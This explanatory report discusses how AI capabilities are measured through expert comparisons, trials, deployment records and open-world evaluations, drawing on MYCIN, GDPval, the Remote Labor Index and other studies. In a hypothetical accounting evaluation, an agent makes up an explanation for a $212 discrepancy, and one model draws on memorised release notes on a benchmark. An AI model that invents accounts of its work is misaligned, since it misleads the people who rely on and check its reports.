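# Expert comparisons and deployment studies as evidence of what AI can do

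## What these studies are and how they differ from benchmarks

Researchers usually measure what an AI system can do with a *static benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks that a program scores automatically. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software repairs, and the result is normally a single percentage. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and two laboratories that run the same one can compare their results. They are a weaker guide to how a model would do on real work, with incomplete instructions, awkward software and a client waiting for the result. Other studies address that question directly, either by comparing AI with working professionals or by examining what happened once people put it to use.

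This report covers four kinds of study. In an *expert comparison*, researchers compare the results of a model and qualified professionals doing the same tasks. A trial of people working with and without AI measures *uplift*, the change in performance that access to AI causes. A *deployment record* is data from a system in use, such as logs, accepted work, revenue or error rates. In an *open-world evaluation*, an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) does one or a few long real-world tasks, and researchers judge it by closely reading what it did. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do, from impact evaluations, which usually involve human subjects and measure the effect of the AI's help as an intervention. Under this distinction, expert comparisons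 and open-world evaluations are capability evaluations, while trials and deployment records are impact evaluations.

### What a score stands for

Benchmarks measure abilities indirectly. Designers choose a task to stand for the phenomenon they care about, then score it with a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short questions, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the ability people say it captures. GSM8K has a fair amount of construct validity for claims about grade-school mathematics, but less for broader claims, such as those about logical reasoning in general.

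Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Only 32.4% compared the model with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the shares may differ somewhat today.

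The gap between score and ability also has a mathematical form. Averaging a model's right answers assumes that its result on question *i*, written φᵢ, equals its true score on that question, θᵢ, plus a random error εᵢ that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems break this assumption, and they propose something closer to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

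Here s(xᵢ) is the shift from the wording of the question, r(h) the shift from settings such as how much randomness the model uses in picking words, and g(c) the shift from context, such as the instructions that precede the question. Asking more questions shrinks the average of the random errors, but it doesn't change r(h) or g(c) if every question in the run shares the same settings and instructions, so a score with a very small margin of error can still be well above or well below the true ability.

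### Why a score can be too high or too low

*Contamination* pushes benchmark scores up. It occurs when test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs from public software projects, is a well-documented case. For each task, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the change it makes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memory of the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human repair, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identifier.

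A benchmark score can overstate ability even when the test has not leaked. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to train for, and that training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks. Benchmarks also leave out most of the complications of a real job. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, gives an idea of how much that matters in software. Its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing repairs by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. As a crude conversion, a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of repairs were fit to accept on the first attempt. METR does not call this a fundamental limit, because the agents had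 no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

The same benchmark can also understate what models can do. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its stronger models often failed them, and they found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, a perfect engineer would score about 84%. The best reported result at the time was 80.9%. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. The score therefore contained errors in both directions, and readers could not have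 worked out the size of either from the score alone.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the benchmark's replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair would pass.

Small token budgets are another reason for low scores (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first, and a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens. But large budgets are expensive across a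 whole benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on a single run in which an agent published a phone app. At that price, running 500 tasks once would cost about half a million dollars per model.

Budget is one part of *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools and money, to bring out the best a model can do. Performance also depends heavily on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. An agent may also fail a task it is able to do because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website), a rate limit or a badly built form. In one long run, a person can clear the obstacle by hand and record the intervention, but doing this across hundreds of tasks is impractical.

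### From single questions to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluation methods on a gradient with five levels:

1. single questions with single answers, as in GSM8K
2. open-ended chat
3. agent benchmarks that count only the outcome, as SWE-bench does
4. agent benchmarks where researchers also analyse the logs of what the agent did
5. open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues judge how closely a study resembles a benchmark by whether it runs in a live or sealed-off setting, how long its tasks would take a person, how many tasks it has, whether people may step in at incidental obstacles, and whether its verdict rests on close reading or one aggregate number. No single feature is decisive, and the same set of tasks can become more or less like a benchmark if the study's design changes. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, human experts grade each *deliverable*,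 the finished work a task requires, such as a report, spreadsheet or drawing. A commonly reported version instead uses an *automated grader*, a model that scores deliverables in place of human graders, and Kapoor and colleagues think this makes it much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

Greater realism along this gradient makes models harder to compare. A handful of open-world runs cannot rank them, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other. The gradient covers only tests of the AI system. It excludes trials and deployment records because their results also depend on the people using the system.

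### One accounting task, five studies

Bank reconciliation, for example, is the monthly job of explaining why the cash balance in a company's books differs from the balance on its bank statement. The figures that follow are invented.

A benchmark would turn bank reconciliation into an exam question. The statement shows $48,200, a deposit of $1,900 has yet to arrive, and cheques for $3,150 have yet to clear. What is the correct balance? The answer is $46,950, which a program can check. A correct answer shows that the model can apply the rule and do the sum. It doesn't show whether the model can find the uncleared cheques, because the question gives their total.

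In an expert comparison, researchers might collect 40 real month-end files, each with a ledger, a scanned statement and last month's workbook. The model and an accountant each produce a corrected workbook and a short memo for the finance manager. Graders then make *blind pairwise comparisons*, in which each grader sees two unlabelled deliverables for the same task and says which is better. Suppose they prefer the model's work in 18 files and the accountant's in 16, and call 6 a tie. The *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's deliverable, is 45% if ties do not count as wins and 60% if they do, so a report must state how it counts ties. Both figures describe quality on those 40 files, but neither includes the time a manager would need to check the model's memo before signing it.

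A trial randomly assigns 30 accountants to work with the AI tool and another 30 to work without it. Both groups make equally few errors, but the average file takes 4 hours with the tool and 5 hours without it, a saving of 20%. The model could have lost the blind comparison badly and still saved this much time if it did the tedious matching of entries and left the judgement to the accountants.

A deployment record might show that a firm did 2,000 reconciliations in half a year, and that staff sent 1,200 of them to an AI system and posted 900 of its results unchanged. The system's apparent success rate is 75%, but those 900 results cover only 45% of all the firm's reconciliations. If staff kept the difficult foreign-currency files for themselves, the 75% figure is distorted by a *selection effect*, which arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases of interest. Even the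 45% figure overstates the system's success if some staff posted results without looking at them.

In an open-world evaluation, one agent gets access to a real company's books, bank portal and email and has to close the accounts for a quarter. It works for several days, writes to a supplier about a duplicate invoice, and gets stuck at a bank login that needs someone's phone. A researcher approves the login and records the intervention. Researchers later read the logs and discover that the agent made up an explanation for a $212 discrepancy. A grader in a blind comparison would probably have missed that unless they happened to trace the figure.

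### Four claims that people confuse

People often report the results of such studies as if they all supported the same conclusion. There are at least four different ones.

| Claim | In the accounting example | Study that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it at least once | An agent closed one company's quarter | Open-world evaluation |
| AI does it as well as experts on these tasks | Graders found the model's 40 workbooks about level with the accountants' | Expert comparison |
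| AI makes workers more productive | Accountants with the tool finished sooner, with no more errors | Trial of people with and without AI |
| AI replaces paid work | The firm buys fewer accountant hours because of AI | Deployment record that also covers spending on people, with a comparison group |

A single success shows that AI can do something once, provided the logs show where people intervened, but it is weak evidence about the next attempt. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a team that publishes only its best run may be describing a very unreliable system. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report success rates per dollar or over many attempts when possible.

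Evidence that a model performs as well as experts does not show that it makes experts faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people did when working with it, and another in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them by 19%.

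Replacement of paid work is the hardest of the four to establish. Logs record what the AI system did, but not what the firm would otherwise have paid someone to do. To find that out, a researcher needs to know how many accountant hours the firm paid for before and after adopting the tool, and preferably the same figures for similar offices that did not adopt it. Accountants might also spend the hours they save on work that nobody had time for before. The Remote Labor Index, a test that uses freelance projects, reports an *automation rate*, the share of projects where graders judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. Despite its name, the rate measures quality on those projects and does not show that any client stopped hiring.

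### An early case: MYCIN

Expert comparisons are much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections. An earlier evaluation of it was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded comparison. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the patients' actual treatments formed a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They rated MYCIN's choice acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings,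 or 65%. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%.

The best of the specialists had 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than MYCIN, so the ten cases are better evidence that MYCIN was about as good as these specialists than that it was superior to them. The paper's significance test rejects only the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good. Yu and colleagues also counted the cases where a majority of raters approved the treatment, and MYCIN and the treatment the patients had actually received each had seven out of ten. In the edited reprint, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, they acknowledge that the number of cases was small, and they leave open whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients' care and what it would cost.

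## Choosing the tasks

A physician picked ten difficult meningitis cases for the MYCIN trial, so the program's 65% result applied only to hard cases of one disease. A hospital that wanted to know how MYCIN would do with routine infections would have needed a trial with different cases.

The same limit applies to every expert comparison, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Suppose a task set contains several kinds of work. Kind *k* makes up a share wₖ of the tasks, and a model succeeds on a share pₖ of them. Its overall score is

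S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a model matches professionals on 50% of office documents but only 2% of design, video and audio jobs. It scores 45.2% if documents make up 90% of the tasks (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 2), and 6.8% if they make up 10%. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would make each score more precise but wouldn't reduce the gap between them.

Those figures are invented, but two studies from autumn 2025 produced results about as far apart. The best model on GDPval won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with experts, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had an automation rate of 2.5%. The two teams chose their tasks in nearly opposite ways.

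### GDPval: starting from the economy

Benchmark designers tend to collect the work that is easiest for them to collect, which is often software. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of research that matched agent benchmarks to US jobs, reports that the benchmarks had 8,622 examples from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million people. They had 676 from management, which employs 11 million. That is about 1,660 examples per million workers in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 61 in management.

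Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, avoided this imbalance by starting from national statistics. The OpenAI team worked down in four steps:

1. They took every sector that contributes more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). There were nine, including manufacturing, health care and finance.
2. Within each sector, they picked up to five occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. To decide what counted as digital, they used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year.
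3. They recruited professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that an expert produced for it.
4. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that the task was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it from the information provided.

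The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI made 220 of them public, five per occupation, and the published results come from these. Experts estimated that the median public task takes 5 hours. A retail executive in the pool described revenue forecasts, competitive analyses and presentations. An industrial engineer described redesigning layouts from measured drawings.

Each step limits what the 47.6% covers. Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations, but physical tasks are out of scope, so a result for nurses concerns their computer work and not bedside care. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation has five public tasks and counts equally in the overall score, so the 47.6% is not an estimate of how much of the $3 trillion in wages pays for work a model can do.

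The experts submitted self-contained tasks that ended in a file, rather than a random sample of their working week. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. An accountant's phone call to find out why an invoice is missing would not qualify, although the spreadsheet that follows might.

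The breadth of the set also depends on how finely one divides the work. The public tasks touch on 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities (63.4%), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks in the paper's count (14.15%). The lower figure is more useful for finding out whether a particular duty is in the test.

### The Remote Labor Index: starting from finished jobs

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, considered using O*NET for *Remote Labor Index* but chose the 64 job categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork instead. They point out that even O*NET's most detailed work activities include items as generic as retrieving information from electronic sources, so the number of activities a test covers is a poor measure of how many types of job it contains.

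The researchers first removed categories that would not suit a repeatable test. These included work that needs a physical presence, a team or conversation with the client, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that a web-based viewer cannot display. They then advertised in the remaining categories, recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Other projects came from people whose work the researchers found online, and a few came from further categories or were specially commissioned. Of the 550 projects collected from freelancers and these additional projects, 240 passed the checks, covering 23 Upwork categories.

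Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Clients had paid for most of them, which is good evidence that somebody wanted the work. The projects took about as long on average as the jobs in a sample of 275 from Upwork. But freelancers chose which projects to offer, and the team then chose which to keep, so they are not a random sample of the market, just as GDPval's tasks are not a random sample of the economy.

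Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, so they would learn little from including them. They removed whole categories rather than individual projects that a model had solved. This makes sense for tracking progress, since tasks that every new model passes can't be used to compare models. But it makes the best agent's score of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240, a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI could do at the time. If the team had added 60 writing projects and the best agent had passed 30 of them, its score would have been 36 out of 300, or 12%.

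### Why one result was 47.6% and the other 2.5%

The top scores came from different systems. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval (the paper's text also gives "just over half", which its own figure contradicts), and Manus, a commercial agent, scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference in systems does not explain the gap, because several models were tested on both. GPT-5 had a 39.0% win rate on GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues count only wins, not ties) and a 1.7% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index.

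The two designs differ in at least five other ways:

| Difference | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Evidence that it affects scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Largely research, writing and office work | Largely design, video, 3D modelling, audio and architecture | Pattern of successes and failures; no controlled test |
| Files | Many documents, spreadsheets and slides | A much wider range, including more media and design files | Scores vary by file type; one prompting experiment |
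| Median expert time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer; no controlled test |
| Instructions | Graders rated 89% of prompts well specified | The team required complete briefs | An experiment with GPT-5 on GDPval |
| Bar for success | Graders prefer the model's work or call it a tie | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a reasonable client | None; nobody has regraded one set by the other's rule |

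The kind of work is probably the largest factor. Agents in the Remote Labor Index succeeded mainly at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They failed at jobs such as long videos (one agent delivered 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes), floor plans that had to match a sketch, and sets of images in which a house had to look the same from every angle. These results fit the idea that agents could do text and simple media but not work that needs repeated visual checking. A proper test would use the formula above to apply one study's success rates for each kind of work to the other study's mix of work. Both studies would first need to report results in the same categories, but they sort their tasks differently.

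Some experimental evidence supports file handling as an explanation for the gap. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images, inspect them and correct any errors, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also prompted it to make other checks and shorten its text, so inspecting the files may not explain the whole increase. On the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files. Even if repairing those files had made all of these deliverables successful, automation rates would have risen by at most about 18 points on average, which is much less than the gap. Poor quality (45.6%) and incomplete deliverables (35.7%) were more common problems.

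The effect of task length is harder to isolate. GDPval win rates were highest for tasks of up to 2 hours and fell steadily for longer ones, but a 20-hour task may also require different software or more judgement than a 1-hour task, and neither team tested shorter and longer versions of the same task.

The two standards for success are closer than the headline figures make them look, since Mazeika and colleagues also count a draw with the professional as a success. But they add the condition that a reasonable client would accept the work, and their evaluators knew which deliverable was the professional's. In GDPval, a deliverable with a flaw that a client would refuse could in principle win because the expert's was worse, though there is no estimate of how often that happened. There is some evidence that usable work lost. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work on which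 GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they rated it bad or catastrophic only about 29% of the time. GDPval scores would have been even higher if usable work had been enough to pass.

The choice of scaffold made a smaller difference in the one comparison available. GPT-5 automated 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects (about four) when it worked through a command line and 0.8% (about two) when it operated a desktop. No agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the average cost was $2.34. A larger budget might have helped, but that is also conjecture.

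Of these differences, complete instructions have been tested most directly by experiment, but they probably explain little of this gap, because Mazeika and colleagues also required briefs that needed no further information. The experiment does show how both results might change in an ordinary office.

### Incomplete instructions and messy files

GDPval's tasks are one-shot, meaning the model gets the whole request at the start and submits its work without hearing from the client again. To see how much the full request helped, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, and the expert graders found that it struggled to work out the missing context.

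The direction of the result is plausible, but the experiment used only one model and an earlier version of the public tasks, so the drop can't be subtracted from the 47.6%. The short prompts left out several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 needed the location of the data more than the advice on method. Patwardhan and colleagues also do not report whether experts redid the tasks from the short prompts. A professional with the same gaps might have done worse too, or might have asked the client for the missing information. A fairer version would give both the model and the experts the short prompt and let both ask questions.

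Another approach is to give fairly clear instructions but make the information hard to find. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a test of this kind. Experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy built four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks, with 91 tasks in total. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the sources contradict one another. To produce a financial model or a board presentation, an AI might have to find a requirement in these files that the task description doesn't mention.

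Each deliverable is scored against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and graders also compare its analysis and presentation with another model's. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Meeting every criterion is a strict standard. If a task had 15 criteria and a model met each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 15 on 3.5% of tasks (0.8¹⁵). Such a model could be useful, but only to somebody who reviews its work.

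Artificial Analysis also worked out the minimum number of files a model must read to pass each check. Among the strongest group of models, the pass rate was about 55% for checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% for those that needed five or more files. This supports the idea that scattered information makes work harder, but checks that draw on many files may also be harder for other reasons. The 91 tasks are less varied than their number suggests, and in some respects amount to four cases, because tasks within a project share a company, its documents and its quirks.

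Graders of AA-Briefcase never compare the model's deliverable with a professional's, so it is not an expert comparison. The results don't show how many tasks a good consultant would complete without missing a criterion, and with thousands of files to search, the answer may be well below 100%. In late 2026, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 Elo points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,796. The Elo score combines the checks with the comparisons between models. It ranks models relative to one another, as chess ratings do for players, so we can't tell from it whether the share of fully correct tasks has moved from 3%.

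### Real assignments that a program can mark

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to test AI on real professional work without using human graders. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for past assignments that had taken them days or weeks. The resulting benchmark covers 55 fields of mostly digital work and has 1,490 task instances, including variants of the same assignment and some that still need a final check.

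Sun and colleagues include a task only if professionals do such work, if it is a whole job rather than a single action, and if a program or a precise set of questions can check the result. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small a task, but moving a running cheetah into another race video qualifies because it involves tracking, cutting out, layering and colour matching. The third rule makes marking consistent but excludes some of the work in which professionals have to decide what to make. For example, designing a role-playing game with monsters is unsuitable because it has no objective target. Reproducing an existing game is suitable because a program can compare the copy with the original, but it requires much less invention. The Remote Labor Index accepts open-ended design work, so it needs human evaluators.

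The best agent in the paper, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, a launch post from a company that supports the project, put the best result at 26%. Both fit the "about 1 in 4" in the press report PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, but its headline invites the reader to think of jobs in general. The result depends heavily on which assignments are in the set. Sun and colleagues sort the public tasks into three overlapping groups, and the same agent had very different results on each:

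| Group | Tasks | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: partly within reach of current agents | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from each field | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest tasks | 38 | 0.0% |

The main agents tested averaged below 1% on the hardest group. This is partly because the team reserved that group for tasks that most current agents fail. The Full-Spectrum group is a better guide to performance across fields, but with only one task per field, it gives almost no evidence about performance in any single field.

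Sun and colleagues also count how many of the 55 fields each test covers, finding 16 for GDPval, 14 for the Remote Labor Index and all 55 for their own test. They drew up the list themselves and used a language model to help place the other tests on it, so full coverage is less impressive than it sounds. Some fields are also covered thinly. Of the 122 public tasks in the later version 1.1, 19 come from business and finance and 19 from health, but only 2 from law and 1 from the social sciences.

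That version also shows how a change of tasks can look like progress. In late 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 45.9% of tasks completed, nearly double the paper's best score of 24.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. On the archived leaderboard for an earlier set of 147 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the same two models scored 38.2% and 34.2%, about 5 and 8 points lower. Some of that gap may come from differences between runs, but the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% reflects the revision of the test as well as the improvement of the agents.

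All four of these designs start from work that people already do or get paid for. Designers can also start from what workers would like to stop doing. ACTION, a research institute led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, says its researchers at the University of Washington chose tasks for JobBench that professionals want AI to take over. A high score on JobBench would help a firm decide what to delegate first, but it would be weak evidence that AI could do the rest of the job, because people may want to hand over the dull parts and keep the difficult ones.

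### Questions to ask of a task set

1. What body of work are the tasks supposed to represent, and how did they get from there into the test? If contributors chose their own examples, ask what they would have been likely to leave out.
2. Which tasks did the designers remove, and in which direction did that push the score? Dropping work that AI already does well lowers it. Dropping meetings and unwritten knowledge probably raises it.
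3. Does the result change if tasks count by value or by hours? Manus completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index by number of projects, but these accounted for $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.
4. How many separate tasks support the specific claim? GDPval has 220 public tasks for a claim about its occupations together and 5 for a claim about lawyers.
5. How much of the job has the person who wrote the prompt already done? Finding the problem, locating the data and choosing the format may be a large part of what an employer pays for.
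6. Is success a matter of beating a professional, satisfying a client or passing every check on a list? Ask how often a competent professional would pass by the same rule.
7. Could the model have seen the tasks? OpenAI published the prompts and files for GDPval's 220 tasks. Mazeika and colleagues released 10 projects and kept 230 private, and Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 of its scored tasks private.
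8. Are two scores from the same version of the test? If the tasks changed in between, look for a model that took both versions.

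## Choosing the human experts and matching the conditions

The word "experts" can cover people of very different ability, even within one profession. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a 2026 test of accountants by Mercor, a company that sells expert labour and evaluation data. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. If the writers were right, a model that scored 45% would do better than junior accountants but worse than mid-level ones. The result might also change if the accountants had twice as long, a bonus for accuracy or a colleague to ask.

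### Who the experts are

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist that covers how researchers design, carry out and report them. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims that models outperform people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite that review to show that researchers commonly test a small group or whoever is easiest to recruit, give people and models different questions, and report no measure of uncertainty.

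Testing people and the model on different questions is the easiest of these faults to fix. Suppose people answer only 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions because their time is expensive, and the model answers all 500. If those 50 happen to be easy, the human score goes up and the model's doesn't. Researchers can correct for this without further testing by also reporting the model's score on the same 50.

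Recruitment is harder to fix. Professionals with plenty of work seldom sign up for a day of paid test tasks, so those who do may be less in demand than their colleagues, or more curious about AI. A researcher can at least describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
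- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use
- the reason for the choice of summary figure, if it is neither the average nor the measure used for the model

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

An AI's lead over human experts can be much larger when measured against their average score than against their best. In the MYCIN trial, the program was 9.5 points ahead of the Stanford specialists' average but only 2.5 points ahead of the best specialist. The best score also tends to rise with the number of people in the study, so a model that beats the best of 3 lawyers might well lose to the best of 30 from the same firm.

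Romero and colleagues would rather not depend on any single group. They propose a scale based on the whole world's population, where a task that a share *p* of people could do has the level

L = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, one person in 100 could do a level-2 task and one in 1,000 could do a level-3 task. To estimate *p*, they take the results of particular groups on school and reasoning tests and ask a language model how everyone else would have done. The scale therefore relies on the language model's guesses about people who never took those tests. The scale is also better suited to general abilities than to professional work. A firm that wants its books closed needs to know how an AI system compares with the accountants it could hire, most of whom are far above the world average at accounting.

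### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. The tasks were four month-end closes, simplified from Mercor's own accounting benchmark. For each, the accountant had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Without AI, the accountants' accuracy averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes.

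Twelve people are enough to establish who won on these tasks. If the accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the standard error of the group's average would be 25/√12, or about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 21% to 53%. The top of that range is still far below 100%, but the range is too wide for a good estimate of how well accountants of this kind perform.

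The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. A model that made a mistake in 14% of its attempts would have about a 5% chance of getting 20 perfect results (0.86²⁰), so even on these four closes, the results don't rule out occasional errors. They are very little evidence of how the model would do on a fifth close, at a company with different files.

Several features of the study probably lowered the human scores. Mercor's task writers had originally designed the tasks to make models fail, adding realistic requirements that are easy to miss and that build on one another. If 8 of the 10 figures in a table depend on a single unpaid bill, for example, an accountant who misses the bill scores 20%, although a manager would see one mistake and send the work back. One of the task writers told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

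The format was also unfamiliar to Mercor's participants. An accountant normally closes the same company's books every month, knows which supplier always invoices late and can ask a colleague about an odd entry. The participants had no history with the company and no colleagues to ask. Claude starts every job under the same conditions unless somebody supplies the background. The study therefore shows fairly well how Claude compares with a temporary accountant on the first day, but less well how it compares with the person who usually does the work.

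Motivation is harder to judge. A flat fee rewards people for finishing early and hourly pay rewards them for taking their time, but neither gives them much reason to double-check a total. Barton's account doesn't mention a bonus for accuracy. His cost comparison uses the US median accountant's wage and comes to $10.35 for each scoring criterion the accountants met, against $0.21 for Claude, a ratio of 49. That ratio is partly due to the accountants' low scores. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost per criterion would have been roughly $3.83 (0.37 × $10.35), or 18 times Claude's. An employer would also still have to pay somebody to check Claude's table.

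Simplifying the tasks made them manageable for one person, but the remaining work was mostly searching closely and following instructions exactly. Barton acknowledges that models are best at these skills and that the result doesn't make accountants replaceable. He calls the participants junior, though in many firms a licence and five years' experience would put them above the lowest grades.

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped accountants, but the models scored perfectly on their own, which left no room for improvement. It compared unassisted people with AI instead. People can't outscore a model that already has full marks, so the interesting result is the size of the gap, which depends heavily on the format and scoring. Barton argues that some new benchmark tasks take many experts tens of hours to build, and Mercor has a commercial interest because it sells that kind of work.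 None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, but a group with nothing to sell should repeat the study with its own tasks before anyone treats 37% as the level of a typical accountant.

### Time, tools and information

The time limit can determine whether human experts or AI agents score higher. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. With 2 hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time.

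A journalist who saw only the 2-hour results could have reported that AI was four times better than experts at AI research. The 32-hour figure combines separate attempts. Nobody worked on one task for 32 hours, so the experiment doesn't show how well one person would have done with that much time.

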